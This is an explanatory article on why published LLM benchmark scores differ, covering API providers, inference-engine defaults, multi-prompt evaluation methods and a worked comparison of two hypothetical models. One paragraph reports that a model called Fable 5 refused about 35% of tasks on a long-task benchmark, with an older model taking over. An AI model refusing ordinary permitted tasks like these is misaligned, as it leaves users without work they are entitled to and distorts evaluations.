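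Published scores for the same model can differ by 10 points. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs, give or take 3 points. Epoch attributes the gap to different settings, but says testers often don't publish their prompt and temperature, which makes the exact cause hard to find.

### Fifteen providers, one model

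Many providers sell access to the same open model, and the choice of provider can change the score more than the choice of prompt. Epoch tested GLM-4.6, an open model, on GPQA Diamond through 15 providers and averaged four runs for each. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, it scored around 80% through Together and Fireworks' own service, but below 40% through Mancer and AtlasCloud.

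Much of this gap came from failed requests. Some providers refused requests because too many arrived at once, and others returned empty or unfinished text before reaching the cap. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted the question as wrong if they still failed. It doesn't normally do this for its published scores, so the test shows what could happen to a tester who doesn't check for errors.

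Other faults are harder to notice. Some providers cut responses off at a lower cap than they advertised. Amazon Bedrock, reached through the routing service OpenRouter, never received the effort setting for gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. A tester comparing those results would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't benefit from more reasoning. Providers also had more trouble with the newer GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3, which suggests that scores are least reliable in the first days after a release.

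The developer of a closed model may route some questions to a different model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1, older Opus models generated about 4% of the output tokens because Anthropic's safeguards had redirected some requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and that Opus 4.8 took over those tasks partway through. The testers reported separate results for the tasks Fable 5 did alone and those Opus contributed to. The first result covers only tasks that Fable 5 did not refuse, whereas people using the service get a mix of both kinds of output.

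### The program that runs the model

A tester who downloads an open model avoids these services but still needs an inference engine, the program that runs the model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five engines with Hugging Face Transformers, a standard reference program. They used the same model, prompt and graphics processor in each comparison, with greedy decoding throughout, and capped reasoning models at 32,768 tokens.

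The widest spread was for R1-Distill 7B on GSM8K. It scored between 78.2% and 78.5% with the reference and three of the engines, 73.5% with LMDeploy and 61.9% with Ollama. Both low scores came mainly from hidden defaults. Both engines added an extra token to the start of the prompt, and removing it recovered 4.7 of the 4.9 points lost with LMDeploy and 7.4 points with Ollama. Ollama also penalised the model for repeating tokens, which is unsuitable for mathematics because working has to reuse the same numbers. Turning this penalty off added 11.7 points. The two Ollama corrections add up to more than the gap, so their effects must overlap.

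The remaining differences come from rounding and from how the engine breaks ties between tokens. They have no consistent direction. On GPQA Diamond, changing how LMDeploy breaks ties lowered the same model's score by 3.5 points, or seven questions.

Pape and colleagues also found one case in which changing the engine reversed the ranking of two models. With the reference program, Qwen3-4B beat R1-Distill 7B on GPQA Diamond by 71 right answers to 66, but with LMDeploy it lost by 70 to 71. A reversal that depends on one question shows only that the models were close. Still, it is easy to run both models on the same engine and name it. Among 2,257 papers that ran open models locally and shared no code, only 36% named the engine.

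### How many prompts are enough?

Even after fixing the provider and the engine, a tester with one prompt has only one of many reasonable wordings. Trying 100 prompts on 1,000 questions would take 100,000 calls per model. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, describe a method called PromptEval that makes a small share of those calls and estimates the rest:

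1. Spread the calls evenly over prompts and questions. With 2,000 calls, each of the 100 prompts gets 20 questions, and each question appears under two prompts.
2. Estimate a quality θ for each prompt and a difficulty β for each question from the marks.
3. For each prompt, use the real marks where they exist and predicted ones elsewhere, and average them.
4. Sort the 100 estimated scores and read off the median and the extremes.

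In the second step, the predicted chance of a right answer is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A prompt with θ = 1 therefore has a 73% chance of producing a correct answer to a question with β = 0, and a 27% chance for a harder question with β = 2.

Without the predictions, the spread across prompts would be mostly noise. If a model gets 80% of questions right, its score on a sample of 20 has a standard error of 9 points, so 100 equally good prompts would appear to differ widely. The estimates correct for some prompts getting harder questions by chance.

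PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of MMLU scores across 100 prompts, using about as many model calls as two ordinary single-prompt runs. Estimating the median takes fewer calls than estimating the extremes. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could get, and the 5th as what an inexperienced user might get. Comparing two models at the median is therefore close to comparing them on a shared prompt, and comparing them at the 95th percentile is close to tuning a prompt for each.

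The basic version assumes that a better prompt helps on every question in the same way. This assumption would fail if, for example, one wording made the model write more and run out of tokens only on hard problems. The tests also used open models from 2024 or earlier, before reasoning models were common. On MMLU as a whole, Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every prompt, although scores within a single subject typically varied by about 10 points.

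In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate how many prompts a tester needs. The tester sets an acceptable error, for which they suggest 1 percentage point with 90% confidence, and decides which changes to the prompt preserve its meaning. A cheap reference model then answers the benchmark under many random prompts, 100 in their experiments. The tester draws smaller samples from these results to find the smallest number of prompts that reliably gives nearly the same average and variance as the full set. Finally, every model answers the benchmark under that many random prompts, and the tester reports the median and the spread.

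This method can require much more computation than PromptEval. It keeps the error within the margin in about 95% of samples, so if scores under different prompts have a standard deviation of s points, estimating the average alone takes roughly (1.96 × s)² prompts. That is 16 full runs of the benchmark for s = 2 and 35 for s = 3. But it makes no assumption about how prompts and questions interact, and it works with any kind of score.

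Llama-3.1-8B gave a safe upper limit on the number of prompts needed for Llama-3.3-70B, but Lior and colleagues also found that this number depends on the model and the benchmark. A small reference model that answers directly may therefore be a poor guide to how many prompts a reasoning model needs. Two models being compared should get the same prompts, so that the tester can measure how much each score and the gap between them vary across prompts.

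### A worked report

Suppose a tester compares two hypothetical reasoning models, Alder and Birch, on 400 competition problems with integer answers. Verma recommends using practice questions to set the token cap, raising it until almost no responses reach it and the score levels off. The tester does this, settles on 64,000 tokens, and doesn't mention the cap in the prompt.

Both models answer each problem zero-shot, four times under each of the same five prompt wordings, which makes 8,000 responses per model and setting. All calls go through the developers' own services at the default temperature, and the tester retries failed requests. The extractor takes the integer in the last box. Responses that have no box or reach the token cap count as wrong. A person reads 200 responses and finds that the extractor misread one.

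| | Alder, top effort | Birch, top effort | Birch, medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 78.0% | 82.0% | 79.0% |
| Truncation rate | 0.5% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Average output tokens | 6,000 | 20,000 | 12,000 |
| Price per million output tokens | $20 | $10 | $10 |
| Output cost per question | $0.12 | $0.20 | $0.12 |

At top effort, Birch leads by 4.0 points. To find the uncertainty, the tester averages each model's 20 marks on every problem and subtracts one average from the other. If the 400 differences have a standard deviation of 36 points, the standard error of the lead is

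36 ÷ √400 = 1.8 points

The 95% interval for Birch's lead runs from 0.5 to 7.5 points. Birch leads Alder by 3.1, 3.6, 4.0, 4.4 and 4.9 points under the five wordings, a spread of 1.8 points, so the order is the same whichever wording is used. Truncation doesn't change the order either, because Birch would still lead by 3.5 points if every unfinished response from Alder had been right and every one from Birch wrong.

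At medium effort, Birch costs the same as Alder and scores 1.0 point higher. If the standard error is again 1.8, the interval runs from −2.5 to 4.5 points, so the test doesn't show which model gives more right answers at that cost.

The tester also uses the saved top-effort responses to calculate the scores at smaller caps:

| Cap in tokens | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 66.0% | 27.0% |
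| 16,000 | 76.0% | 51.0% |
| 32,000 | 77.8% | 72.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.0% | 82.0% |

The report supports the conclusion that Birch solves more problems of this kind than Alder when both work at top effort with 64,000 tokens, probably by 0.5 to 7.5 points. It doesn't show that Birch is better value. A company whose product stops every response at 16,000 tokens should choose Alder over Birch at top effort, but should test Birch at medium effort under that cap before ruling it out.
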